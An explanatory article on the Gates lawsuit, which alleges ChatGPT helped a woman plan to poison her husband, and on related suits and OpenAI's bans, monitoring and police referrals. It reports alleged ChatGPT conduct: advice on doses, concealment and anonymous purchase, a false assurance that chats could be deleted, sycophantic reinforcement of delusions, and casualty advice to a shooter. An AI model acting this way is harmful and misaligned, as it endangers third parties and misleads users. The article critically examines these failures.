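# OpenAI's response to the Gates lawsuit, and the other suits that link ChatGPT to killings

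## The Gates lawsuit and the criminal case that preceded it

On 5 November 2026, James Gates, a cybersecurity worker from Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife, Cheryl Gates, plan to poison him while their marriage was breaking down. The case is Gates v. OpenAI Inc., number CGC-26-641965 in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him*. OpenAI responded that it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement.

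Police arrested Cheryl Gates in October 2025 over an alleged poisoning, but prosecutors dropped the attempted murder case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. No court has found that she tried to poison anyone. In his lawsuit, the plaintiff is asking a Californian court to hold OpenAI responsible for its part in a crime that prosecutors in North Carolina did not think they could prove. Since 2024, other plaintiffs have also sued chatbot makers, accusing them of damaging users' mental health or of coaching them towards suicide and murder.

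ChatGPT is a program that answers users in ordinary written language. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and it was the first AI chatbot to reach the wider market, according to Court Watch's *the rabbit hole when a i helps kill*. It runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one word fragment at a time. OpenAI trains the model further to give useful answers and refuse some requests. The company occasionally replaces the model but keeps the product's name, so a plaintiff who calls ChatGPT defective usually has to specify which model was running. Gates blames GPT-4o, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, according to Hoodline's (2025) coverage of an earlier suit over the same model. OpenAI has since retired it from ChatGPT.

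Most of what the public knows about the chats comes from Gates's complaint, the document that opens a civil suit. A complaint gives the plaintiff's version of the facts before anyone has tested it. Gates included screenshots of some chats, which are stronger evidence than assertion alone, but his side chose which ones to file. At a trial he would have to show that his account is more likely true than not. The prosecutors in Charlotte had to meet a much higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt.

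### The chats, according to the complaint

The fullest retelling of the complaint is 24 Канал's *ChatGPT допоміг жінці планувати вбивство чоловіка* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, so its details are two steps removed from the complaint itself. In this account, the couple had been together for ten years and had two children. Cheryl Gates had stayed at home with the children, then went back to work about two years before the suit because the family needed the money. She is a paediatric occupational therapist, and she spent hours writing reports for each new patient. Her husband suggested that she use ChatGPT for templates. Within a few months she was also using it every day at home, for children's activities and garden ideas.

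Money troubles later led the couple to discuss divorce, and she began talking to ChatGPT about the marriage. Gates alleges that the chatbot then served as "an echo chamber and amplifier" for his wife's growing mistrust. She came to believe that he was spying on her and meant to leave her and the children with nothing. According to the summary in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, she also believed he was abusive. Gates read the chats only after police had obtained the logs. He says ChatGPT gave his wife new reasons to fear him and portrayed him as controlling and aggressive. He counters that he had not hired a lawyer and has no criminal record or documented history of mental illness.

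These rebuttals are weaker than they look, because a clean record is little evidence of how someone behaves at home. Cheryl Gates's side of the marriage is also missing from the public account, and her lawyer did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the suit. This matters because part of the case depends on the claim that her fears were delusions that ChatGPT fed. If some of her fears had a basis, ChatGPT's early replies that took them seriously would seem more like ordinary support than flattery, though that would not make help with planning a poisoning any more acceptable.

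According to Gates, his wife raised the subject of poisons as a matter of self-protection, asking ChatGPT about a poisonous plant and saying that her husband might feed it to her without her noticing. At least 25 exchanges touched on poisons, according to 24 Канал, and at some point the calculations in them began to concern a person of a particular body weight. Gates alleges that the replies went on to cover amounts, concealment, and local shops where a buyer could stay anonymous. He also alleges that ChatGPT assured his wife she could permanently delete the chats, which he says is false because of how the service stores data.

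Much of the complaint depends on that shift in the questions. Someone who fears being poisoned has reason to ask what is dangerous and what the symptoms are, but much less reason to ask how to hide a substance in somebody else's drink. Gates alleges that OpenAI had no safeguard to end the conversation even once the requests had become plainly suspicious.

### The summer of 2025 and the handwritten note

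Gates says the attempts on his life took place between June and September 2025. He says the energy drinks he had every morning began to taste bitter. The worst episode lasted 72 hours, with heart symptoms, abdominal pain, severe weakness and confusion that left him unable to write a coherent text message. His six-year-old son filmed him in that state. The police case concerned only two days, which Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband’s energy drink* (2025) gives as 12 July and 18 August.

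Accounts differ on when he started to suspect something. KFYI's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), a radio station's digest of reports by NBC News, USA Today and Bloomberg, dates his suspicions from July, when he fell badly ill after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home. Daily Pioneer reports that he suspected his wife only in September, when he found a note in her handwriting. Both could be true, since he could have suspected his drinks well before he suspected his wife. The difference matters because someone who suspected a tampered drink in July had good reason to see a doctor and keep the can, and a defence lawyer would ask him about both.

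The note listed substances and dosage plans, with some entries marked "lethal". It began with two reminders, one to clear all conversations and one to log out of ChatGPT. Of the evidence made public, the note most strongly connects the chats with a real-world plan, because it mentions ChatGPT on the same sheet as the list. As reporters have described it, though, the note does not record that anyone carried out the plan.

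Gates took the note to the police. The police report number begins with 20250901, which looks like a date. If it is, officers opened the file on 1 September 2025, two weeks after the second alleged poisoning. That would fit a note found at the very start of the month.

### Two arrests and four charges

Police first arrested Cheryl Gates on 7 October 2025, for stalking and damage to property, and then released her, according to CBS News' *North Carolina school therapist accused of trying to poison husband's energy drink*, which relied on reporting by its Charlotte affiliate, WBTV. The court documents that WBTV reviewed included allegations that she had stalked her husband, broken his window and put a tracking device on his vehicle. The complaint, by contrast, describes her as fearing surveillance herself.

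On 8 October a magistrate issued a warrant for her arrest on two further, much more serious charges. James Gates applied for custody of the children on the same day. The timing is poor evidence either way. A defence lawyer could have used it to question the accusation, since a parent in a custody dispute gains from an accusation against the other parent, but a father who believed his wife had poisoned him would also be unlikely to wait before applying.

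Detectives from the domestic violence unit arrested her again on 10 October. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's statement that day, *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025), lists charges of attempted murder, contaminating food or drink to render a person mentally incapacitated or physically helpless, stalking, and damage to property. CMS is Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools, her employer, but police said the case involved no pupil, teacher or school building. The court reportedly refused her bond on 13 October and set her next appearance for 30 October.

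Cheryl Gates's husband sued OpenAI more than a year after her arrest and about seven months after prosecutors dropped the case against her. 24 Канал has the order wrong, reporting that he sued about a week before a grand jury indicted her in October. An indictment in October 2025 is quite possible, because felony cases in North Carolina normally go to a grand jury.

The North Carolina General Court of Justice's *Warrant for Arrest* (2025) has two counts. The first alleges that Cheryl Gates attempted with malice aforethought to kill her husband. The second alleges that she contaminated an energy drink with prescription medications, intending to cause "a black out condition or incapacitation". Attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and a person who wants someone to black out does not necessarily want him dead. Prosecutors may charge both and leave a jury to decide on each. The attempted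 murder count names no drink, substance or method, which shows that in October 2025 the police had a specific act in mind only for the lesser aim.

Both counts give the offence date as 8 July 2025, the day the ChatGPT research described by police began and four days before the first day James Gates reported being incapacitated. The warrant's "on or about" wording would cover that gap, but the date suggests that detectives built their timeline from the chat records rather than from any particular can.

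### What the police had

Police gave a magistrate an affidavit, or sworn statement, to get the warrant. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) quotes from it. Police stated that Cheryl Gates used ChatGPT between 8 July and 29 September to research lethal and incapacitating drug combinations, and that she had also looked into several plant poisons. They wrote that they could establish from her email, her ChatGPT and Meta messages, and Apple records that she had researched, bought and "attempted to carry out her plan".

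If police opened their file on 1 September, the research went on for another four weeks while they investigated. Neither the affidavit passages in NTD nor the reports of the lawsuit explain this overlap.

In her workspace at the couple's home, officers found syringes, medical droppers, scales, medications and a kit for filling capsules. 24 Канал also reports gloves, poisonous seeds and the tracker under James Gates's vehicle. Many of these things have innocent uses, and some are common in households with young children, but a capsule-filling kit and scales beside a list of doses are harder to explain innocently. James Gates also gave police evidence that he was incapacitated on the two days and that his drink contained a foreign substance. In the son's video, investigators noticed a white, powdery residue at the bottom of an energy drink can. They checked ten shop-bought cans of the same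 drink and found no such residue.

The comparison was sensible, and it suggests that the powder was not a normal part of the product. But the police needed a laboratory result to identify the powder, and the accounts of the investigation mention none. According to the affidavit, James Gates had not gone to hospital or sought any treatment, so there was no medical record to rely on either.

### Where the police and the complaint differ

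The police affidavit and the complaint draw on the same chats and agree about the research, the energy drinks and the equipment in the house, but they differ on ChatGPT's role. In the affidavit, Cheryl Gates "utilized" ChatGPT for research, much as she might have used a search engine. In the complaint, as quoted by KFYI, ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" the attempt. The chat log therefore serves as evidence against Gates in the criminal case, as her emails do, and against OpenAI in the lawsuit.

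The police and Gates each attribute the initiative to the party they need to hold responsible. Police had to show a magistrate that one person had probably committed a crime, so it didn't matter whether a chatbot had encouraged her. Gates has to show that the product contributed something of its own. Both descriptions could be true, since a person can seek help with a crime and a chatbot can also encourage her. Judging how accurate each one is would require reading the whole log in order, from the early conversations about the marriage to the later ones about poison.

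The complaint also dates the first attempt to June 2025, a month before the first search in the affidavit. If James Gates was already drinking something harmful in June, his wife either acted before the research that the police dated or had done earlier research that they did not include. Either possibility matters to a suit against OpenAI, because a poisoning that came before the relevant chats could not have resulted from them. The 24 Канал account is too far removed from the original to be strong evidence of the timing, and a court would consult the log.

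The complaint describes a man in severe distress for three days, with heart symptoms. According to the affidavit, he stayed at home. That does not refute the complaint, because people do stay home with frightening illnesses, especially if they attribute them to a virus or too much caffeine. But it leaves his own description and a child's video as the main evidence of how ill he was.

### Why prosecutors dropped the case

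Prosecutors dismissed the attempted murder and food contamination charges in April 2026. They cited insufficient evidence, in particular the lack of a provable "overt act", according to KFYI. To convict someone of an attempted crime in North Carolina, the state must prove that the defendant intended the crime and committed an overt act, meaning an open step towards the crime that went beyond preparation. Reading about poisons is preparation, and so, in most cases, is buying them or writing out a list. Putting a drug into a drink that one's husband is about to pick up would count as an overt act, but prosecutors did not have enough evidence to prove that step.

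It remained unproved because police had too little preserved physical evidence and there was no medical documentation. A blood or urine test in the days after 12 July or 18 August might have shown a drug that James Gates had no reason to take. Without that result or an identified substance from a can, a jury would have had evidence of a plan and an illness, but no firm evidence linking them. The contamination charge had the same problem because it also depended on proving that something was in the drink.

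The reports do not make clear how this fits with the can and its white residue. Investigators evidently had at least one can to examine. Perhaps the powder was never identified, or it came from a can that nobody could tie to either date. The prosecutors, who had seen the full file, thought the remaining evidence was not enough for a criminal trial.

The dismissal is not an acquittal, and because North Carolina sets no time limit on felony charges, prosecutors could in principle refile these if new evidence appeared. The dismissal also does not establish that the chats were harmless, and it leaves Cheryl Gates under no formal suspicion. After the suit was filed, the Mecklenburg County District Attorney's Office declined reporters' requests for comment on the case.

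The stalking and property charges were separate from the poisoning allegations and did not depend on what was in a can. KFYI names only attempted murder and food contamination among the charges that prosecutors dropped in April. It also reported in November 2026 that no criminal charges against Cheryl Gates were pending, so the stalking and property charges had ended by then too, either by dismissal or in some other way.

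### What Gates claims and what he wants

The complaint has nine causes of action against OpenAI and Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). A cause of action is a separate legal ground on which a court could grant a remedy. Plaintiffs often plead several on the same facts so that the suit survives if a judge dismisses some. Nine causes of action therefore do not necessarily mean nine different wrongs.

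The underlying grievance is that OpenAI put user engagement ahead of safety. Gates's lawyer argues that products like ChatGPT exploit people's emotions to hold their attention, referring to the months of talk about the marriage. The missing safeguard against suspicious requests is a separate claim. In principle, a court could accept one and reject the other, since a chatbot might be sober in tone and still give out dangerous information, or flatter a user for months and then refuse the first question about poison.

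Gates also names Altman as a defendant, alleging that he put profit before safety by weakening OpenAI's protections, in particular by loosening the limits on answers about illegal substances. Running a company does not by itself make an executive liable for everything it does. A plaintiff generally has to point to something the executive personally did or directed, so Gates would need evidence of decisions at the top of OpenAI, which the chats cannot provide. Whether the law allows any of the claims against a chatbot's maker is a separate dispute.

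Gates seeks unspecified damages for physical, emotional and financial harm. He reports post-traumatic stress disorder, insomnia, emotional exhaustion, and losses to his income and reputation. He also seeks punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. The lack of medical records, which was a problem for the prosecutors, could also weaken his claim of physical harm. The lower standard of proof helps him, but he still has to show that he swallowed something and that it made him ill. His claims of psychological injury are less exposed to this objection, because finding a list of poisons in his wife's handwriting may well have caused him to lose sleep whether or not his drink was poisoned.

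Two of the other remedies would affect people well beyond the Gates household. One is an order that OpenAI detect and interrupt conversations in which users plan violence against particular people. His own case shows that such an order would be hard to write. On his account, his wife spoke of protecting herself, so a filter for explicit threats alone could have missed her, at least at first. Detecting her plan would have required analyzing how the conversation developed over many messages, without cutting off people who really are afraid of a partner and have good reason to ask about poisons.

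The other is "algorithmic disgorgement", the forced deletion of models or data that a company had no right to keep. American regulators have used it against companies that trained software on improperly collected data, reasoning that a company should not keep software built from data it has no right to. Gates objects to what a model wrote rather than how OpenAI obtained its data, so he is asking the court to extend the remedy beyond that use. Since OpenAI has already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, an order to delete that model alone would change little for current users.

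## How OpenAI bans users and reports them to police

In response to the Gates lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had banned the user and "provided information to law enforcement as part of their investigation into this case", according to Daily Pioneer. The company also called safety a top priority and, according to the Memphis radio station 1070 WDIA, mentioned expanded crisis resources and stronger safety features in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not dispute what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Cheryl Gates in either report.

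OpenAI did not say when it banned her. In the police affidavit, detectives stated that she was researching drug combinations on ChatGPT until 29 September 2025. Unless she had a second account, OpenAI had not banned her by then, six weeks after the second of the two days on which her husband reported being incapacitated. The ban therefore almost certainly came too late to affect the alleged poisonings. OpenAI may have banned her in October 2025, when police arrested her, or as late as November 2026, when reporters asked about the lawsuit. The later date would be much more embarrassing for OpenAI, because her account would have stayed open for a year after her arrest for attempted murder.

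The company also did not say whether its own systems had flagged the chats. If they did and staff dismissed the alert, Gates can argue in court that OpenAI knew of the danger. If they did not, he can argue that the monitoring was inadequate.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI volunteered the information or police demanded it. OpenAI can refer a user to police on its own initiative, or police can serve the company with a warrant or subpoena. The phrase "as part of their investigation" suggests that police already had the case and came to OpenAI. In the second half of 2025, governments made 75 requests for the content of users' accounts, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of them, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. If Charlotte detectives served a warrant for the chats that autumn, it is one of the 75. They could also have read the chats on a seized phone or laptop,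 without OpenAI's help.

### From a flagged message to a closed account

OpenAI's first safeguard is the model itself. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that would help someone commit violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence, according to its post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The Gates lawsuit alleges that this safeguard failed. Cheryl Gates allegedly talked to ChatGPT for months, and OpenAI has written that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It published this in *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, the same summer as the alleged poisonings.

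A second layer monitors users whether or not the model refuses. It includes classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat", and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Hash-matching can't detect a plan that a user has just typed, so detecting violence depends mostly on software that interprets language.

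Messages are hardest to interpret when each one looks harmless. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026 that some risks become clear only across a long conversation or several conversations, and said it had made ChatGPT better at recognising them. Gates's account of his wife's chats, in which questions about poison began as self-protection, fits that description.

OpenAI also responds to user reports and external notices, and aims to review them as quickly as possible, according to its policy page *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026. The company tells the person who complained, "as appropriate", whether it took action, so it can choose not to tell them.

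Trained staff then assess what the software or an outsider has flagged. They can review the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software may pick up an alarming phrase and miss the intent behind it. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the usage policies, or send the case on for closer review. If the breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

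OpenAI's staff need only believe that a user broke the company's rules to ban them. No judge reviews the decision, and the user need not have committed a crime. The ban on Cheryl Gates is therefore poor evidence that she tried to poison anyone, though it does suggest that someone at the company eventually looked at her account and thought she had broken the rules.

Until recently, OpenAI had few published options between a warning and a ban for users who dwell on violence. On 30 October 2026, six days before Gates sued, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The company said these features would start to roll out within weeks. They resemble part of what Gates wants a court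 to order. However, software that looks for fixation could still miss a user who asks calm, practical questions.

### When OpenAI goes to the police

In most cases, OpenAI takes no further action after banning a user. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more detail, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

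That threshold was narrower in August 2025, when OpenAI disclosed that reviewers could refer a case to police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*). OpenAI offered support to users who discussed suicide or self-harm and did not refer them to police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, made the change public on 26 February 2026 in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the criteria had become more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. Staff can now refer a case when some of these are missing. She also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the revision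 came before the letter. It is unclear whether the revision came before or after the Gates chats.

In April 2026 OpenAI published the threshold without the words "serious physical" and did not explain the change. It kept the word "imminent", which fits poorly with the new flexibility. Violence is hard to call imminent when the user has given no hint of when it might happen, so decisions now depend heavily on the judgement of the people reading the chats.

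OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, the only such figure it has published. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no total for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to an arrest. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether the looser threshold produced more referrals, or whether any additional ones were useful.

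That figure suggests that OpenAI now probably brings more users' chats to the attention of police than police ask to read. Governments made 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, about twice as many as in the previous six months. Even if requests double again, they will come to fewer than 150 a quarter. The same page gives no number for accounts banned over violence, but it lists 126,597 child safety reports in six months. American law obliges companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find. No comparable general duty covers threats of violence, so OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting them and decides what to publish about it. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including ban counts or a breakdown of referrals.

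In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his chats to the county sheriff, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a USA Today report. Police checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of the threatening messages he was sending her, and arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, under a deal that gave him eight years' probation and no prison term.

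In the other case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, according to Rijo, who found the case among the links OpenAI offered as proof that referrals disrupt violent plots.

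The lawyer also objects that investigators received only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The same thing happened in Florida, where an officer noted that the file contained only one side of the conversation. A person's own words may be enough to judge whether he is dangerous, although a violent story written at a chatbot's prompting reads differently without the prompt. But investigators can't use such a file to judge whether ChatGPT encouraged him.

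In the Gates case, James Gates filed screenshots that show ChatGPT's replies, and he read the chats only after police had obtained them. If OpenAI's usual referral leaves out the replies, the Charlotte police probably got the log by warrant or from a device. Two cases from 2026 are weak evidence of what OpenAI did in 2025, but the wording of OpenAI's statement supports the same conclusion.

### The account in Tumbler Ridge

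In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. The chats contained graphic descriptions of mass violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, an American law firm that represents plaintiffs against OpenAI. Edelson's account of the debate relies on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

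On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and younger stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed a teacher and five pupils aged 12 or 13, and injured 27 people before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack.

O'Leary confirmed most of the sequence in her letter. She wrote that the software had found the account and that reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She added that OpenAI would refer the same account to police under its revised criteria. The chats had not changed, so the company was conceding that its old threshold had excluded a case it now thinks police should have seen.

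She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed the account, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then gave the details to police.

The second account became more important in September 2026, when the magazine Mother Jones published an investigation into the chat logs. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) summarises the findings. Van Rootselaar had discussed mass murder with ChatGPT for months, and she seems to have confided in it closely in the weeks before the attack. According to the article's headline, ChatGPT also gave specific advice on how to cause more casualties. OpenAI had closed her first account eight months before the shooting, so any chats from the final weeks must have been on another account. OpenAI says it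 did not identify that account until it was too late.

The monitoring system banned a user for violent content, then failed to notice when she came back and resumed the subject. That is much harder to defend than the decision of June 2025, which many people could defend as a hard call about a teenager who wrote disturbing things but named no date. The findings also raise the question of what ChatGPT wrote in reply to her. In her letter, O'Leary discussed what the user had planned and what the staff had decided, but not ChatGPT's replies.

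Altman's apology was OpenAI's main response to the town. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", he said of the banned account, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. O'Leary promised the Canadian government a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular reviews of how sensitive the automated systems should be. OpenAI's long public post on violence that April did not mention Tumbler Ridge, an omission Dupré criticised in *Too Little, Too Late*.

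Police had already visited Van Rootselaar for welfare checks and had temporarily taken weapons away, according to Particle News' *OpenAI declined to alert police after ChatGPT flagged suspect’s violent plans*. Particle News is a news aggregator and a weak source. If its account is right, officers would have had good reason to take a report from OpenAI seriously, whereas without that history they might have given low priority to a single report of violent writing from an American company. One could also argue that police already knew of the risk and that OpenAI had little to add, but that argument seems weaker. Nobody can know what police would have done with a referral, or whether it would have prevented the attack.

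The families of the people killed and of a girl who survived her injuries filed seven suits against OpenAI in April 2026. Surviving pupils and teachers filed 30 more in September. The plaintiffs accuse the company of failing to alert police and of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" through ChatGPT (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The province of British Columbia has also sued, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the killings.

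### The account that staff restored

Doe v. OpenAI concerns a user whom the company banned and then reinstated. An anonymous woman in San Francisco filed the suit on 9 April 2026. The user is her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old technology entrepreneur. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint by her law firm, Edelson, alleges that he developed delusions while using GPT-4o and stalked her with its help.

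Doe alleges that on 28 August 2025 OpenAI told the man it was closing his account for activity in a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban, and would consider no further appeals. The next day it told him that it had closed the account by mistake and apologised for the inconvenience.

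He then wrote to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team to complain that his paid subscription had not come back. One email linked to a ChatGPT-generated report about Doe that used her full name and scored her behaviour. Staff advised him to check that he had logged in to the right account. He answered that he needed help very fast, that it was a matter of life or death, and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too quickly to read them. According to Doe, OpenAI restored his full subscription.

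Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on 13 November 2025. She named the user, gave his email address, called him her stalker, and said he was sending the ChatGPT reports to her family and business contacts. She asked for a permanent ban. The next day a support agent called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks the man left her threatening voicemails, and on 6 January 2026 he sent a text asking who was going to kill her. Later that month police arrested him on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him to a mental health facility, but on 8 April another order released him because the state had taken too long to move him there. Doe sued the next day.

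OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The company found the accounts within about a day of the lawsuit, five months after Doe had given it the man's name and email address.

Some of Doe's allegations are better supported than others. She has no access to the man's chat logs. Her account of the ban and its reversal is fairly strong, because he copied her on his emails to OpenAI. She can also produce her own letter and the reply. Her claim about what the staff saw is weaker. She alleges that the reviewer who restored the account was looking at an account that contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But she learned of those titles from a screenshot that the man sent her around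 25 September, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so both conversations may have started after the review.

The reversal may also have an innocent explanation. The man was obsessed with breathing and believed that sleep apnoea was suffocating unborn children in enormous numbers. Software that screens for weapons of mass destruction could plausibly have flagged calculations about suffocation and mass death. A reviewer who saw no weapons would then have been right to call the flag a mistake, and would not have had to check for the real danger, a delusional man fixated on a particular woman. OpenAI now says that its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour. If they did so in August 2025, the logs would show whether they missed the fixation or did not think it serious enough.

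The explanation does not account for the unanswered warning in November. By then OpenAI had a letter from the alleged victim, and its rules prohibited harassment whether or not a weapon was involved.

### Whether OpenAI should report more

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a law that would require online services to report serious threats, though not every message about killing people. A legal duty would take the decision away from executives, who have commercial reasons to avoid a reputation for informing on customers. It would also make companies follow the same rule. Someone would still have to decide which threats were clear enough to report, and the article concedes that such a law might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear that the threat was credible and imminent.

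The scale of ChatGPT makes that decision harder. Suppose that a billion people use it and that one in every 100,000, or 10,000 people, is planning to attack someone. Suppose also that the software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag 9,900 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, so roughly 99 of every 100 flags would be false. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the software's accuracy. Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms, but they would have to read the private conversations of about a million innocent people.

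Users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might report some to police, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. People tell ChatGPT things they would not put in an email, and some of the anger came from learning that a stranger might read them.

Mistakenly referring a user to the police can do more harm than mistakenly banning them. Officers may arrive at the home of someone who has broken no law, and *Closing the Reporting Gap* warns that their presence can frighten people and lead to serious harm. The article proposes expert screening to reduce that risk but accepts that screening cannot remove it. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody. His detention may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if his lawyer is right, he was punished severely just for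 what he typed.

If OpenAI reported more users to the police, some people would stop telling ChatGPT about their problems. More than a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide every week, according to OpenAI data reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Given that number, OpenAI's decision to keep the police out of self-harm cases makes sense, but people who need help may also send messages that suggest a danger to others. A person may have violent thoughts that horrify them and want help getting rid of them. Someone who fears a partner may ask about poison for the reason that Cheryl Gates allegedly gave. If these users expect a visit from the police, many will stop asking, and some will lose a chance to be directed to a doctor or a helpline. This harm is difficult to measure because there is no record of the messages people decide not to send.

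These objections are strong against a rule that would send every alarming chat to the police, but much weaker against the changes that the Tumbler Ridge and Doe cases suggest. Software and about a dozen human readers had already reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, and some of the readers thought the police should know. Referring the few cases on which trained reviewers disagree would require no additional scanning and would probably produce few false alarms. In Doe's case, the victim wrote to OpenAI and identified herself, so the company did not need to search anybody's chats to find her. Reliably answering such letters would barely reduce users' privacy. It would require enough qualified staff to read them and some protection against malicious complaints, since a stalker could also report the person he is stalking.

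OpenAI could also warn the person in danger, which Doe wants the court to require. Whether the law requires the company to protect people who are not its users is in dispute. A warning works best when the chats identify the target and the threat is plain, as in the Florida case. But if OpenAI had written to James Gates in July 2025, it would have told him what his wife had been confiding about him. She had said she was afraid of him, and if her fears had any basis, the letter could have put her in danger.

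### A ban after the police have the case

Once police are investigating, a ban can do little. It stops the user from getting more help through that account, but they can still open another, as Van Rootselaar did, or use a rival chatbot or a search engine. A ban may even hinder the investigation, because OpenAI normally tells users that it has banned them. A suspect who receives that message learns that somebody has been reading the chats and may start destroying other evidence. James Gates went to the Charlotte police only after finding the note in September 2025, and his wife was allegedly still using ChatGPT for research until the 29th. Any detectives working on the case by then may have preferred her account to stay open, so if OpenAI waited until after her arrest to ban her, the delay does not by itself show carelessness.

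Chat records are usually more valuable to an investigation than banning the user. In the Gates case, police got the dates of the alleged research from these records, but prosecutors lacked physical evidence, which no chat log could supply however promptly OpenAI cooperated.

If OpenAI acted only after detectives contacted it, the ban did not protect anyone from the poisonings James Gates alleges. It now mainly affects Cheryl Gates, who faces no pending charges and can no longer use the account, though OpenAI's rules allow her to appeal.

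## How GPT-4o is said to have encouraged harm

Gates and the other plaintiffs who blame GPT-4o make much the same argument. They say OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT often, so it built a model that agreed with them, remembered them and wrote to them like a friend, and that people then trusted it as they would trust a person. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a suicide, makes this argument most plainly and blames OpenAI's "deliberate design decisions". Gates also alleges that once his wife trusted the chatbot, it answered questions that it should have refused.

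The evidence for this account is uneven. Researchers have studied flattery in chatbots quite thoroughly, but they have studied long conversations less. Nobody has tested the whole sequence from flattery to an attempted killing, and no experiment could do so ethically.

### Training on users' approval

A chatbot's agreeable manner comes mostly from the later stages of its training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until it writes answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them rather than correct them.

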